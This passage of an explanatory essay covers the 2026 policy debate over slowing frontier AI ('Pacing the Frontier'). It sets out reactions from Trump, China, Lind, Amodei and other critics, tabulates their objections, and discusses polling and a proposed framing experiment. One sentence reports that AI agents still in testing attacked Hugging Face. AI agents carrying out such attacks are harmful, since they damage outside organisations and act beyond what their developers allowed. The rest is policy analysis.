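Asked by reporters about a slowdown on 13 September, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", and said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". Americans also objected that China would never slow down. China was hostile to the proposal too, and suspected that it was a way to hold the country back. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

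On 19 September Trump wrote that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and could deal with bad conduct through existing criminal and civil law. Michael Lind defended that position in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so each field's existing rules should cover it, with changes where necessary. He claims Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, as an ally. Khan had written that companies are not exempt from existing law, but she added that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside enforcing it.

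Lind's approach suits a scan-reading program, which a medical regulator already supervises. It is poorly suited to the danger Amodei described, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and no customer was using them in any field.

The administration's position was less firm than Trump's remarks suggested. In a second essay in November, Amodei noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He now proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still called a full pause undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits. He also rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that careful developers can change the odds.

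Some safety advocates thought Amodei gave the benefits too much weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei felt obliged to begin with AI's great potential and asserted it without arguing for it. The complaint is fair about the death toll, because a reader can't tell from either essay how many deaths Amodei thinks his own plan would cause.

### How often critics argued from lost cures

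One critic, Thayer (2026), argued in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* that the industry should shift its attention from self-improving AI to AI that cures cancer, with safety and public benefit in mind. Despite the title, this is partly compatible with Amodei's proposal. Both men are wary of self-improving AI, and a limit on it would still let developers apply their current models to medicine.

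The table sorts the objections of nine American critics of the letter and the September essay. Thierer and Trump each appear twice.

| Objection | After the July letter | After the September essay |
|---|---|---|
| China would not slow down, or would take the lead | Thierer, Catalini, Qu | Trump |
| Existing law or narrower rules would be enough | Doshi | Trump, Lind |
| Leading companies want to restrict everyone else | Thierer | |
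| The signatories could stop by themselves, or were showing off | Sinofsky, Samira Khan | |
| AI should be curing cancer | | Thayer |

Four of the nine critics based their arguments on China, and only one on cures. The sample is small, and most of it comes from reactions selected by a newsletter, so the proportions are only a rough guide. They suggest that the lost-lives argument was not the main obstacle to pacing in 2026, at least among prominent critics.

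One probable reason is that the people asking for a slower pace had also promised the cures. It would have been difficult to accuse Amodei of forgetting the sick when he began with his father's death and his own cancer. The argument from China also doesn't depend on a forecast about medicine. It applies to military AI as much as to drug discovery, so safety advocates can't answer it by exempting medical uses from a rule.

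### What the public thinks

An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", found that most US adults held this view. That helps explain why politicians might favour a slowdown, but someone can think AI is moving too fast without having considered the harm a delay would cause. Similarly, Anthropic's survey shows that many people worry about jobs, but not whether they would change their minds about regulation if they believed that AI could save a relative.

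To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read different arguments before asking them about the same rule. One group could read about patients who might die during a delay, another about the risk of a catastrophe, a third about both, and a fourth about neither. The wording would need care because framing had a strong effect in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. With about 1,600 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups.
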